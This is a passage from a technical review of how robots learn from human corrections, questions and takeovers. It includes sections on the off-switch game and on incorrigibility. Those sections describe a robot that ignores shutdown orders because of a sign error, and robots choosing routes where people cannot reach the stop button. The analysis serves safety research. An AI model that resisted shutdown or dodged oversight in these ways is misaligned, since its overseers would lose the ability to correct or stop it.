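If the owner doesn't push, the same rule lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.22. The robot is treating the lack of a push as evidence of permission, which is reasonable only if the owner was watching. If the owner spends half the time looking at a screen, the probability should fall only to 0.39.

The figure of 0.94 also depends on the robot considering only two explanations. A third possible owner might not mind about laptops but want cups carried low, and would also have pushed with probability 0.73. If all three are equally likely before the push, the laptop and cup-height explanations each end up at 0.48, so the robot can infer that something was wrong but not which of the two it was.

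Later pushes can help the robot choose between the explanations, but treating them as independent evidence risks making it overconfident. Under the two-explanation model, a second push would raise the robot's confidence from 0.94 to above 0.99, even if the owner was only finishing the movement that the first push began. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) therefore interprets a series of pushes together instead of one at a time.

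### Saying what the push was about

An owner who tells a robot "don't spill coffee on my laptop!" makes clear in one sentence what several pushes might leave unclear. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (Lee et al., 2026) presents FLEX, a system that uses remarks to determine which features belong in the reward function and demonstrations to determine how much weight each one gets.

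A robot's list of features can lack something that matters, describe the right thing too narrowly, or include something that doesn't matter. FLEX has one operation for each fault and runs them in a fixed order after every remark. ADD prompts a language model to check whether the current features already cover the remark. If they don't, the model names a new feature, such as distance to the laptop, and writes the code that computes it. GENERALIZE prompts the model to identify the purpose behind the remark and widens features to match, so that "laptop" may become "electronic device". MASK then checks each feature and drops any the task doesn't need.

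Lee and colleagues first tried FLEX on a grid of 81 squares, in seven scenarios that covered every combination of the three faults. They scaled the results so that 0 was the worst possible path and 1 the best. FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that started with a long list of features and could only remove them scored as low as 0.43. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list at once produced scores between 0.64 and 0.99.

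A harder test gave a simulated robot arm a series of five remarks, with the objects changing between them. In the coffee version, the user first says "go near the bowl", wrongly thinking the bowl matters. The user then tells the robot to stay away from the laptop, and later to ignore the bowl. In the fourth scene, a phone lies in the same place as the laptop, and the robot avoids both. The user is satisfied, but the robot has no feature for phones and avoids this one only by luck. When the laptop is gone in the fifth scene, the robot moves toward the phone. FLEX generally learned the right reward after one or two remarks and kept it, while the other methods got worse as the number of remarks grew.

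The fourth scene is a warning about all the feedback in this section, because people correct only the behaviour they can see.

FLEX's operations make mistakes too. In 105 trials of each, ADD was wrong 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If the errors were independent, about one remark in six would involve at least one error. Lee and colleagues also had 12 people type their own remarks to the simulated arm. They used simulations because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically. The participants rated FLEX significantly above the add-only method on task performance, understanding of intent and avoiding unwanted changes. They rated it significantly above the remove-only method on understanding of intent alone. The researchers later combined the remarks with expert demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

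The participants conveyed preferences that the researchers had assigned to them, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. A language model would guess these easily, but Lee and colleagues accept that its common sense breaks down for personal or surprising preferences. FLEX may generalize too far for an owner who worries about one particular laptop but is happy for coffee to pass over an old calculator. FLEX also doesn't use the degree expressed in a remark like "stay *even further* away", since it learns all the weights from demonstrations.

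### When the person knows that the robot is learning

People change what they do once they notice that a robot is learning from them, but the methods so far treat the person as someone who reacts while the robot observes. An owner might drag the cup much further from the laptop than necessary to make the point. A robot that takes the push literally would infer that the owner wants the cup kept a metre away.

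*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes the situation as a game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters of the reward function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of parameters. Because they share a reward, both benefit when the person teaches and the robot learns, so neither teaching nor learning has to be programmed as a separate goal. Exact solutions take too much computation for most real tasks, because the best strategy depends on everything the robot might come to believe.

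Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a small example in which a literal-minded robot can't be corrected. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side. The robot thinks it more likely that they want one at the side and one on top. The person puts a block at the side, which is the only good move for the first shape and one of two good moves for the second. If the robot gave the first shape probability b beforehand, it now gives it

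2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2 the result is 0.33, so the robot still favours the second shape and puts its block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have added a block at the side and finished the same wrong shape. Whenever b is below one third, the person cannot get the shape they want, whatever they do.

The robot can resolve this by assuming that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape could have placed a block on top, which would have made the goal clear even to a robot that interprets moves literally. Since they didn't, the robot can conclude that they want the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough, whatever the robot believed at the start, in games where every goal has its own distinctive move and the person loses nothing by signalling. They tested this on the block-building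 task, so we don't yet know how often real chores meet those conditions.

Other researchers have objected that a robot that looks for hidden messages may do worse when the person isn't sending any. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. That seems a fair point about the blocks, but it is less reassuring when an owner bumps the arm by accident, because the robot might respond more strongly to that too.

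### The off-switch game

The best-known use of assistance games concerns the stop button. A robot that maximizes a fixed reward, such as one for fetching coffee, has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee while off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its switch working. In their model, the robot can take a proposed action immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it.

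Their argument has four premises:

1. The robot's goal is to maximize value for the person.
2. The robot is unsure of the action's value, and gives some probability both to its being good and to its being bad.
3. The person allows the action if it is good for them and presses the switch if it is bad.
4. Waiting costs nothing.

Waiting is therefore strictly better than either alternative, because the person lets the robot act if the action is good and stops it if the action is bad. If U is the action's value and being switched off is worth zero, waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), whereas the best the robot can do alone is the larger of average U and 0.

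If an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Switching off yields 0. Deferring to a perfect judge yields an average of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the judge blocks every bad case.

Real judges make mistakes. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

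This is above zero as long as e is below 3/7, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong two times in five. But how much error the robot should tolerate depends heavily on how unsure it is. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only if the person errs less than about one time in 50. Premise 4 also becomes fragile, because even a perfect judge adds just 0.2 points, and a short delay could easily lose more than that.

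Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the general trade-off for a noisily rational person and a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to wait = σ² · s − |μ| · c

Here, s is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty in the robot and good judgement in the person both favour waiting. The paper's example of the opposite extreme is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a good estimate of what it should do and the toddler does not, so people would not want the car to offer the child a stop button.

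In the same paper's simulations, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions available to it. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making robots as unsure as possible.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person with limited reasoning who sends the robot messages, which may be a burden to send. They again find that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's values.

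### When the robot's assumptions are wrong

The second premise requires the robot to consider it possible that its action is bad. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when a programming error rules that out. In its example, a risky action is worth either +2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a plus sign where there should be a minus, so it calculates the two possible values as +2 and +54. Both values favour the action, so the robot carries on after a shutdown order, however the order changes the probabilities it gives them. A faulty robot takes the action when it is worth −50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the person's average result by 2.5 points, more than the person could ever gain from the other cases.

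Carey then tried some obvious repairs. Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders makes the game worth playing again, with an average value of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can press the button if one is available. A large reward for shutting down leads even a sound robot to switch itself off. Giving the robot whatever reward it would have earned by continuing works if avoiding the button carries a small penalty, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

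Another proposal was that the robot obey for a trial period, check how well it predicts the person's orders, and keep obeying if it predicts them badly. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell two actions apart. It sees the person order what looks like the same action every time, scores its predictions as perfect, and after the trial always performs the wrong one of the two.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already listed wrong models as a question for future work. They also noted that a robot with other ways of learning about the person's values might disable its switch, collect that information and then decide for itself. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, not on everything else being correct, and he thinks it feasible to describe such a system within the framework of assistance games. Industrial robots already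 have something similar, since an emergency stop normally cuts power to the motors whatever the software has calculated. But an emergency stop doesn't prevent a robot from choosing routes where people are less likely to press the button. A coffee robot trained only to complete deliveries, for example, could learn to travel behind its owner's back.

Overconfidence also has a partial remedy. In work that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac cite, Bobu and colleagues had a robot check whether any of its explanations accounted for what the person did. If none did, the robot lost confidence in its model and held back. This would help when an owner pushes the arm away from a sleeping cat and the robot has no feature for cats. It wouldn't help if the push also happened to move the cup away from a laptop, because the robot would then have a wrong explanation that fitted the push.

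### Robots that ask for help

In the off-switch game, the robot announces every doubtful action and waits. An owner would soon tire of this, so researchers have tried to make robots ask only when they need to.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, did this for robots that plan with a language model. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. Language models often give a confident answer in such cases, so the confidence scores alone are a bad guide to when to ask. The system, called KnowNo, corrects for this with a statistical method known as conformal prediction:

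1. The language model proposes four possible next steps. The system adds a fifth option, "not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a score between 0 and 1.
2. Beforehand, the developers collect a few hundred example situations, 400 in this case, and label the right option in each. For every example they record 1 minus the score that the model gave to the right option.
3. They sort these numbers and find the one that covers the share of cases they want to get right. For a target of 85% and 400 examples, this is the 341st smallest.
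4. If that number is, say, 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

In the microwave case, "plastic bowl" might score 0.5 and "metal bowl" 0.3. Both pass the threshold, so the robot asks. The method guarantees that the options kept include the right one at least 85% of the time, as long as new situations resemble the examples. Ren and colleagues set the threshold slightly more strictly to allow for an unlucky set of examples. The guarantee doesn't require a good language model, because a bad one makes the robot ask more questions. The robot asked in 86% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 67% with Google's PaLM 2, at about the same rate of correct plans.

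On a real arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, KnowNo planned correctly in 76% of trials, against a target of 75%. A robot that never asked for help planned correctly in 41%. KnowNo asked at least once in 92% of trials and needed help at 58% of steps. A simpler rule that reached the same success rate asked at 72% of steps.

KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of plan but not the movement. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose correctly 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks, because the arm sometimes failed. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly. Unlike the off-switch calculation, which weighs how bad an outcome would be, it counts all errors equally, so a robot that meets its 85% target could make most of its mistakes with metal bowls.

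*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it chooses. The robot draws ten possible movements from its policy and uses a learned model of the world to predict where each would lead. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words and scores them against the instruction, along with the option "none of the above". If one movement is the only option to pass the threshold, the robot performs it. If several options pass, it asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" passes, it asks the person to take over, because clarifying the instruction won't help.

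The researchers also had the vision-language model list what the person might have meant before it scored anything. A model told to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" tends to assume the user is right-handed, especially if all ten movements go to the right. Listing both possibilities made the model less overconfident.

Answering a robot's question takes less effort than taking over control, and the new method replaced some takeovers with questions. When a real arm sorted cups into bins using this method, people had to step in for an average of 6% of its running time, counting each question as one step of control. That compares with 10% when people watched and stepped in when they chose, and 16% when the robot called for help because several copies of its policy disagreed. On a harder task, fitting a block into a hole, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%, in the same order. Disagreement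 between copies is a poor sign that the robot needs help, because there are often several good ways to pick up a cup.

Vision-language-action models have no list of plans to score. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead looks for signs of uncertainty in the individual pieces of a model's output and trains a second model to recognize patterns over time that show the robot needs help. It found conformal prediction useful mainly as a baseline. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still uses a calibrated threshold, but sets it by running whole tasks and counting failures. A threshold tuned on single movements could not account for a slightly doubtful grip on the coffee cup that looks harmless at first but causes a spill ten seconds later.

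## Learning from moments when a person takes control

If a robot doesn't ask for help in time, the person watching it can take over. A takeover, which many papers call an intervention, is a period in which a person controls the robot or car and its policy's outputs have no effect. By contrast, the robot stays in control during a correction, such as a push. Someone who takes over has to start from wherever the policy has left the robot, perhaps with a tilted cup already above the laptop, whereas a demonstrator chooses where to begin, usually with the cup upright on the counter.

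### Why copying demonstrations isn't enough

These awkward starting points are valuable because ordinary demonstrations rarely include them. Suppose a coffee run takes 100 steps, and a policy trained by imitation has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step. If it recovered from every mistake immediately, an average run would contain one bad step. But skilled demonstrators seldom tilt the cup, so the training data rarely show how to level it. If the first mistake spoils every step after it, an average run contains about 37 bad steps. Researchers call this problem compounding errors, and in the worst case the number of bad steps grows with the square of the task's length.

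A policy can match recorded behaviour closely and still perform badly. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) retrained a simulated self-driving car on takeovers. Its driving score rose from 61.8 to 71.4 out of 100, even though its planned paths ended up slightly further from recorded driving (0.91 metres on average, up from 0.87).

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a way to collect the missing data in 2011. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works like this:

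1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
3. Have an expert label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these labels to the earlier data, retrain the policy and repeat.

The policy now learns what to do after its own mistakes. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a limited loss in performance, the total performance lost to the policy's errors grows only in proportion to the task's length.

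The labelling is awkward for people, though, because the expert has to say how they would steer while the policy does the steering, and they can't feel whether their answer would have worked. In 2019, Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), in which the person watches the robot and takes over when they think it is getting into trouble. Only the stretches they control join the training data. Many recent papers use the name DAgger for a baseline that copies takeovers, which is closer to HG-DAgger.

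Someone still has to watch the system the whole time. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *FlowPRO* that DAgger and HG-DAgger don't learn directly from the failed actions. The policy learns what the expert did, but it isn't trained to avoid what it was doing before the expert took over.

### What a takeover means

When the coffee robot's owner takes control, the robot's last few actions may have been bad, and the owner's actions may be good ones to copy. Or the owner may have been nervous, and the robot was about to go around the laptop anyway.

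Drivers may also take over for reasons that have little to do with danger. Ren, Zeng and colleagues studied takeovers of driver-supervised cars in three Chinese cities in *Improving While Deployed* (2026). Navigation problems, such as failing to follow the route at a right turn, accounted for 35.8% of takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%.

Bıyık describes a method called MILE that models the decision to take over. In simplified form, its formula is

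P(takeover) = Φ(value of what the person would do − value of what they expect the robot to do − c)

Here c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose c is 1 and the owner scores the detour at −7 and the laptop route at −9. The owner takes over with probability Φ(1), or 0.84, if they expect the robot to cross the laptop, and Φ(−1), or 0.16, if they expect it to take the detour.

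The formula uses what the person expects the robot to do, not what the robot actually plans. An owner who wrongly expects the robot to cross the laptop will take over just as readily as one who is right. MILE therefore learns a model of the person's expectations alongside the robot's policy.

MILE treats the absence of a takeover, like the lack of a push, as approval from a person who was watching. But because taking over requires effort, this approval only means that the behaviour was good enough. With the same numbers, an owner who expected the robot's route to be half a point worse than their own would let it continue 69% of the time. An owner who trusts the robot too much will also let it continue, since they expect it to do the right thing.

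### Reaction time and blame

As with live ratings, people react late. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 21 metres during a delay of 1.5 seconds. If training penalizes only what the car was doing when the driver took the wheel, it may miss the earlier decision that caused the problem.

Copying has a further problem in driving, because the policy usually learns to predict several seconds of movement at once. A recording that begins two seconds before a takeover shows the car's own mistake, followed by the driver's correction. A policy trained to copy the whole recording learns to make the mistake and then swerve late.

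A simple remedy is to mark all actions in a fixed period before each takeover as undesirable. *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for the last ten steps. At the 20 steps per second used to record its demonstrations on a real arm, that would be half a second. If the person reacts more slowly, the original mistake falls outside the period and counts as acceptable behaviour. A longer period would include the mistake but would also mark more of the good actions before it as undesirable.

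### Learning from the failed actions

Xia and colleagues' Action Preference Optimization (APO) trains a vision-language-action model on actions from before and after a person takes over. DPO needs a preferred and a rejected action from the same situation. Real robots seldom provide such pairs, because once a robot has knocked something over, it is hard to recreate the situation it was in before. APO instead labels each action separately as desirable or undesirable. It labels the person's actions as desirable, along with the robot's own actions outside the ten blamed steps, so it treats a lack of intervention as approval.

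As in DPO, the method gives each action an implied reward, r = log(π / π_ref). Training then tries to raise

- λ · σ(r − z) for a desirable action
- λ · σ(z − r) for an undesirable one

Here σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and z measures how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. The weight λ is larger for desirable actions that the policy still predicts badly, and for undesirable actions that it is close to repeating. Xia and colleagues added these weights because their models choose movements from a list of numbered steps. Choosing a step next to the correct one is almost harmless, but ordinary training on probabilities treats it the same as a wildly wrong movement.

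In four simulated tasks, the starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time on average. Training it to copy the takeovers gave 39.0%, and APO gave 48.0%. A version of DPO that used random noise to create its rejected actions did worst, at 37.0%, which suggests that real failures are more useful than invented ones. On a real robot arm fitting a square piece onto a stick, APO raised success from 65% to 85% after 20 runs with takeovers, while copying left it at 65%. Each method had only 20 test trials, so APO succeeded 17 times and copying 13.

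APO also reduced forgetting. When the researchers retrained the simulated policies on takeovers from altered scenes, copying lowered success on the original tasks from 39.3% to 30.7%, while APO raised it to 45.3%.

FlowPRO records real pairs of failed and successful attempts that start from the same point. When the operator sees a mistake, the robot rewinds to just before it. A headset shows the camera image from that earlier moment so that the operator can put the objects back in place. The operator then does that part of the task correctly. Because the operator chooses how far the robot rewinds, a slow reaction matters less.

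Wu and colleagues also change the training objective, because DPO looks only at the difference between the two actions. Let r again be an action's implied reward. Rewards of +1 for the good action and −1 for the bad one give the same DPO loss as −3 and −5. In the second case, the policy has moved away from both actions and may do something that nobody demonstrated. FlowPRO adds a term for each action:

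extra loss = −½ · [log σ(r) + log σ(−r)]

This term is smallest when r is zero and grows as r moves away from zero in either direction. Its sum over the two actions is 1.6 for the first pair of rewards and 4.1 for the second, so training now favors the first pair. The robot's model produces continuous movements, whose probabilities are hard to calculate, so in practice r measures how much better the policy predicts the action than the reference does.

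The failed and successful attempts share only their starting point, so for later moments in the failed attempt, a program draws a smooth curve from the robot's position back to the successful path and treats it as the preferred action. Nobody has performed these movements, so the method assumes the curve is safe to follow. After the first round, each training batch contains 70% new data, 15% from earlier rounds and 15% from the original demonstrations, to help the policy keep its existing skills.

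Tencent used FlowPRO in its robot model HyVLA-0.5. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) reports tests on a two-armed robot after three rounds of training, with 300 trials for each result. FlowPRO succeeded 99% of the time at inserting bottles, 99% at capping a pen and 98% at plugging in a USB connector, compared with 93%, 88% and 86% for copying. It took 16 seconds to insert the bottles, while copying took 27. These results are stronger than APO's and come from many more trials, but the method needs a scene that someone can return to an earlier state, which is possible with a bottle on a table but not with a car in traffic.

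### When the person's actions are unreliable

APO and FlowPRO both treat the person's actions as good. In *BEE*, the robot learns how far to trust them. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, start with a vision-language-action model that they don't retrain. This model proposes a movement, and a small second policy adjusts it. Another model learns from takeovers to predict how a person would change the proposal, and how much people's changes vary along each dimension of movement, such as the angle of one joint. The adjusting policy tries to earn as much reward as possible while limiting

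deviation = average of ((policy's action − predicted human action) / spread)²

The average runs over all the dimensions. When the robot plugged in a phone charger, the changes people made varied about three times as much in one joint as in another, so the same departure from the human action counts about nine times as much in the more consistent joint. The policy has more freedom in the variable joint to improve on what people did.

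Across three real tasks and one simulated one, BEE succeeded 91.2% of the time on average, up from 38.8% before this training. A competing method, RLT, which gives the person's actions equal weight in every dimension, reached 57.5%. DSRL, which cannot use takeovers, reached 42.1%. People controlled the robot for 30.5% of the training steps with BEE and 49.0% with RLT. Part of BEE's advantage is that it learns faster, since RLT also reached 96.7% at charging the phone when it had about three times as much data. For two of the tasks, the success rates cover only the final, most precise phase.

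In Zhao and colleagues' tests, a version of BEE that learned directly from the raw human actions, without the prediction model, was among the weakest. However, consistent actions aren't always correct. If an operator always holds the charger slightly too high, the spread will be small and the policy will stay close to that wrong height. Zhao and colleagues also found the estimated spread less reliable where there were few takeovers, and they have not yet extended the method to several operators.

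Humanoid robots make takeovers much harder. In *ROVE* (2026), researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities had an operator in a motion-capture system control a robot's whole body and hands. The policy pauses when a supervisor sees a likely failure, and the operator tries to match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hand back or spend time adjusting. The researchers call this the adaptation stage and separate it from the recovery that follows.

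ROVE trains a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each situation. The reward drops by one point for each step and by 500 for a failure. When a person takes over, the system also subtracts 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage. Everything before that moment, including the operator's fumbling, therefore appears to lead to failure, while the recovery afterwards doesn't. In one comparison, the robot successfully erased a whiteboard in 13 of 20 trials with the penalty at the end of adaptation and in 10 of 20 with it at the start of the takeover, which is only weak evidence for the later timing.

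ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that beat its current value estimate, so its value function reflects the better recoveries in the data, whereas an ordinary one would average good and bad recoveries from the same situation. It then labels as positive the 30% of movements that most improve the robot's prospects and trains the policy to favour them. The value function also learns from videos of people doing the tasks with their own hands, because these show recoveries that the robot's recordings lack.

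Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, trained on the same kind of recordings, did worse than the policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often copied the operators' hesitation.

Takeovers can also improve the reward model. A general reward model may give wrong scores for a particular robot or workplace, and reinforcement learning will then train the policy on those errors. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real-Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhou, Ao and colleagues, 2026) describes ARHI, a method that keeps most of the reward model fixed and uses small updates to adjust its scores during training. ARHI turns occasional takeovers into frequent training signals for both the reward model and the policy. In six real tasks, it reduced human effort by 28.0% compared with strong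 alternatives. Its performance also fell 47.6% less when conditions changed.

### Takeovers on the road

TakeAD avoids relying on unreliable people by using a program as the driver. The program has access to the exact position of every vehicle in the simulator. It takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision or when its steering differs from the policy's by more than a set amount. Liu and colleagues first train the policy to copy these takeovers. They then train it with a variant of DPO to favor the program's action over the one the policy had rated most probable.

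The original policy completed 25.4% of 220 difficult routes on time and without violations. One round of copying the expert program's actions raised this to 29.8%, preference training alone raised it to 33.2%, and doing both raised it to 34.9%. The full method reached 40.8% over several rounds, with little further gain after the fourth. The expert program completed 83.5% of the routes. These results support training on the rejected actions as well as the expert's. However, the program has no reaction delay and doesn't get nervous, so the results provide little evidence about human drivers.

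Ren and colleagues used 11,162 takeovers by real drivers and safety testers. Their method looks for a better path than the one in the recording:

1. For each moment, the system assembles more than 130 possible six-second paths. Most are the car's own plans and random variations of them. Up to five are the driver's recorded manoeuvre, started between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds earlier.
2. A scoring model learns to favour paths close to good recorded driving. It also learns to mark down recorded paths that contain a takeover within the next six seconds.
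3. If another path scores clearly higher than the recorded one in the six seconds before a takeover, it becomes the new training target. Otherwise the recording stays.
4. The driving model trains on the resulting targets.

Shifting the manoeuvre earlier doesn't always work. In two of the researchers' four examples, some of the shifted versions left the road, so the system also needs the car's own plans to choose from.

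Ren and colleagues tested the models in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. The original model passed 70.9% of them, copying the takeovers raised this to 75.3%, and the new method reached 81.6%. Copying slightly lowered success when another car cut in, from 86.9% to 84.9%, while the new method raised it to 92.7%. In one scene, the original model braked too gently and hit a pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder and stopped in time.

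The early manoeuvres seem to matter. In a separate comparison, a version with only the half-second shift passed 75.3% of the scenes, and one with all five shifts passed 81.5%. The system did better when it replaced 34% of the targets before takeovers than when it replaced 78%. However, the other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. On a real road, braking earlier would change how the driver behind reacts.

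### How good the person has to be

The methods differ most in how far they trust the person who takes over.

| Method | The person's actions | The robot's actions before the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | All worth copying | Not used |
| APO | All desirable | Bad for the last ten steps, acceptable before that |
| FlowPRO | Good from the rewind point onwards | Bad from the rewind point onwards |
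| BEE | Reliable only where people are consistent | Judged by the task's reward |
| ROVE | Clumsy at first, then of mixed quality | Treated as leading to failure |
| TakeAD | Right, because a well-informed program chose them | Worse than the program's |
| Ren and colleagues | Often useful, but late or unnecessary | Suspect for six seconds |

Copying people's actions during takeovers worked fairly well on Tencent's robot, where operators could rewind and prepare, and modestly improved the driving model. It slightly lowered average success in Xia and colleagues' simulations and clearly harmed the humanoid's performance. These results fit the idea that copying works when the person's actions are good, but the experiments also differed in their models, tasks and amounts of data.

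Needless takeovers are still a problem for these methods. If a nervous owner takes the controls while the coffee robot is already turning away from the laptop, APO marks ten good steps as undesirable. Ren and colleagues' scoring model reduces the problem somewhat, because it can still choose one of the car's own plans as the target. But it also learns to give lower scores to every recorded path that leads to a takeover, even if the driver had no good reason to intervene.

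## Training one model on the experience of many deployed robots

People take control of the robots only occasionally, but recordings of the robots acting alone are also useful for training. When a whole fleet runs the same policy, one robot's fumbling of a cup can help improve all the others, provided the training method can distinguish which recordings to imitate. Recent fleet experiments mostly rely on a person to give each run a single label, success or failure.

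### How RECAP scores a run

RECAP is the method behind a vision-language-action model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The name stands for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL is reinforcement learning. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π*0.6*, apply it to laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes, with the same simple reward for every task:

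- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 at the last step if the run succeeds
- a large penalty at the last step if the run fails

A successful run therefore scores roughly minus the number of steps it took, and a failed run scores far lower. The system rescales the scores for each task to lie between −1 and 0.

Suppose a robot has up to 20 seconds to deliver a coffee. The 10-second route over the laptop scores −0.5 and the 14-second detour scores −0.7. If the person marks both deliveries as successes, RECAP's reward is higher for the laptop route, as it would be with a hand-written time penalty.

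Like ROVE, RECAP trains a value function to predict the total still to come. The function spreads its prediction over 201 bins, spaced 0.005 apart from −1 to 0. During training, it learns to give a higher probability to the bin containing the total that the run went on to earn. The estimate V is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. If the function gives an 80% chance to −0.4 and a 20% chance to −1, then V is −0.52.

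RECAP uses these estimates to work out which parts of a run went well:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

In the coffee example, 50 steps take one second and give a total reward of −0.05. If V rises from −0.50 to −0.42 in that second, the advantage is −0.05 − 0.42 + 0.50 = +0.03, because the robot has made more than a second's worth of progress. If the robot instead drops the cup and V falls to −0.70, the advantage is −0.25. The value function can therefore locate the mistake even though the person gave only one label for the whole run.

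### From scores to a better policy

RECAP next labels each advantage positive or negative, using a threshold that engineers set for each task. According to an earlier version of the paper, *π*0.6* (2025), they usually chose a threshold that about 40% of the newly collected data would pass. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they let only 10% pass because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy. An action labeled "positive" is therefore better than most of what the robot has been doing, but it may not be good.

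During training, the policy receives this verdict as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", just before the recorded movement in its input. It learns to reproduce both good and bad movements, each under its own label. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the policy also learns what the robot does on average. During deployment, the policy always receives "Advantage: positive". The value function no longer has to run, so the method adds no delay.

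In mathematical terms, the improved policy is

π(a) is proportional to π_ref(a) · (π_ref(a | positive) / π_ref(a))^β

where π_ref stands for the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data. With β = 1, the formula reduces to π_ref(a | positive), which is simply what the model does when it reads "Advantage: positive".

Suppose the robot grips a cup by the rim in 80% of the recordings and by the handle in 20%. The rim grip is labeled positive 25% of the time and the handle grip 90% of the time. Overall, 38% of grips are positive, and handle grips make up 0.18 / 0.38 of those, or 47%. The label alone raises the handle grip from 20% to 47%, and the next round of data will contain more of it. Setting β to 2 would raise it to 76%, but Amin and colleagues mostly avoid high values because these can produce aggressive movements.

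RECAP labels every movement from a saved takeover as positive, regardless of the value function's estimate. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act well and that stepping in can disrupt a run. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone. The robot refines details such as speed through practice.

A full training run starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. Engineers fine-tune the pretrained policy on demonstrations of one task, let the robots practise, and retrain both models on everything collected for that task so far. Each round of retraining starts from the pretrained models rather than the previous round's, which Amin and colleagues found avoids drift. A policy that continued from the last round would carry forward any faults in its weights, and the next round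 could add to them. The recordings are kept, so the robot doesn't lose what it learned, but bad labels also remain. If a rater wrongly passed some runs in the first round, the second round trains on them again. Each round of retraining takes an average of about 200 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

### What practice added

The table combines the success criteria and run counts from the two versions of the paper.

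| Task | What counted as success | Practice runs |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | One item folded and stacked within 200 seconds | 300 without takeovers in each of two rounds |
| Eleven kinds of laundry | The item folded and stacked within 500 seconds | 450 without takeovers, 287 with |
| Double espresso | Every step done within 200 seconds, with no spills or dropped parts | 414 without takeovers, 429 with, in one round |
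| Cardboard boxes | Box built, labelled and stacked within 600 seconds | 600 without takeovers and 360 with, in each of two rounds |

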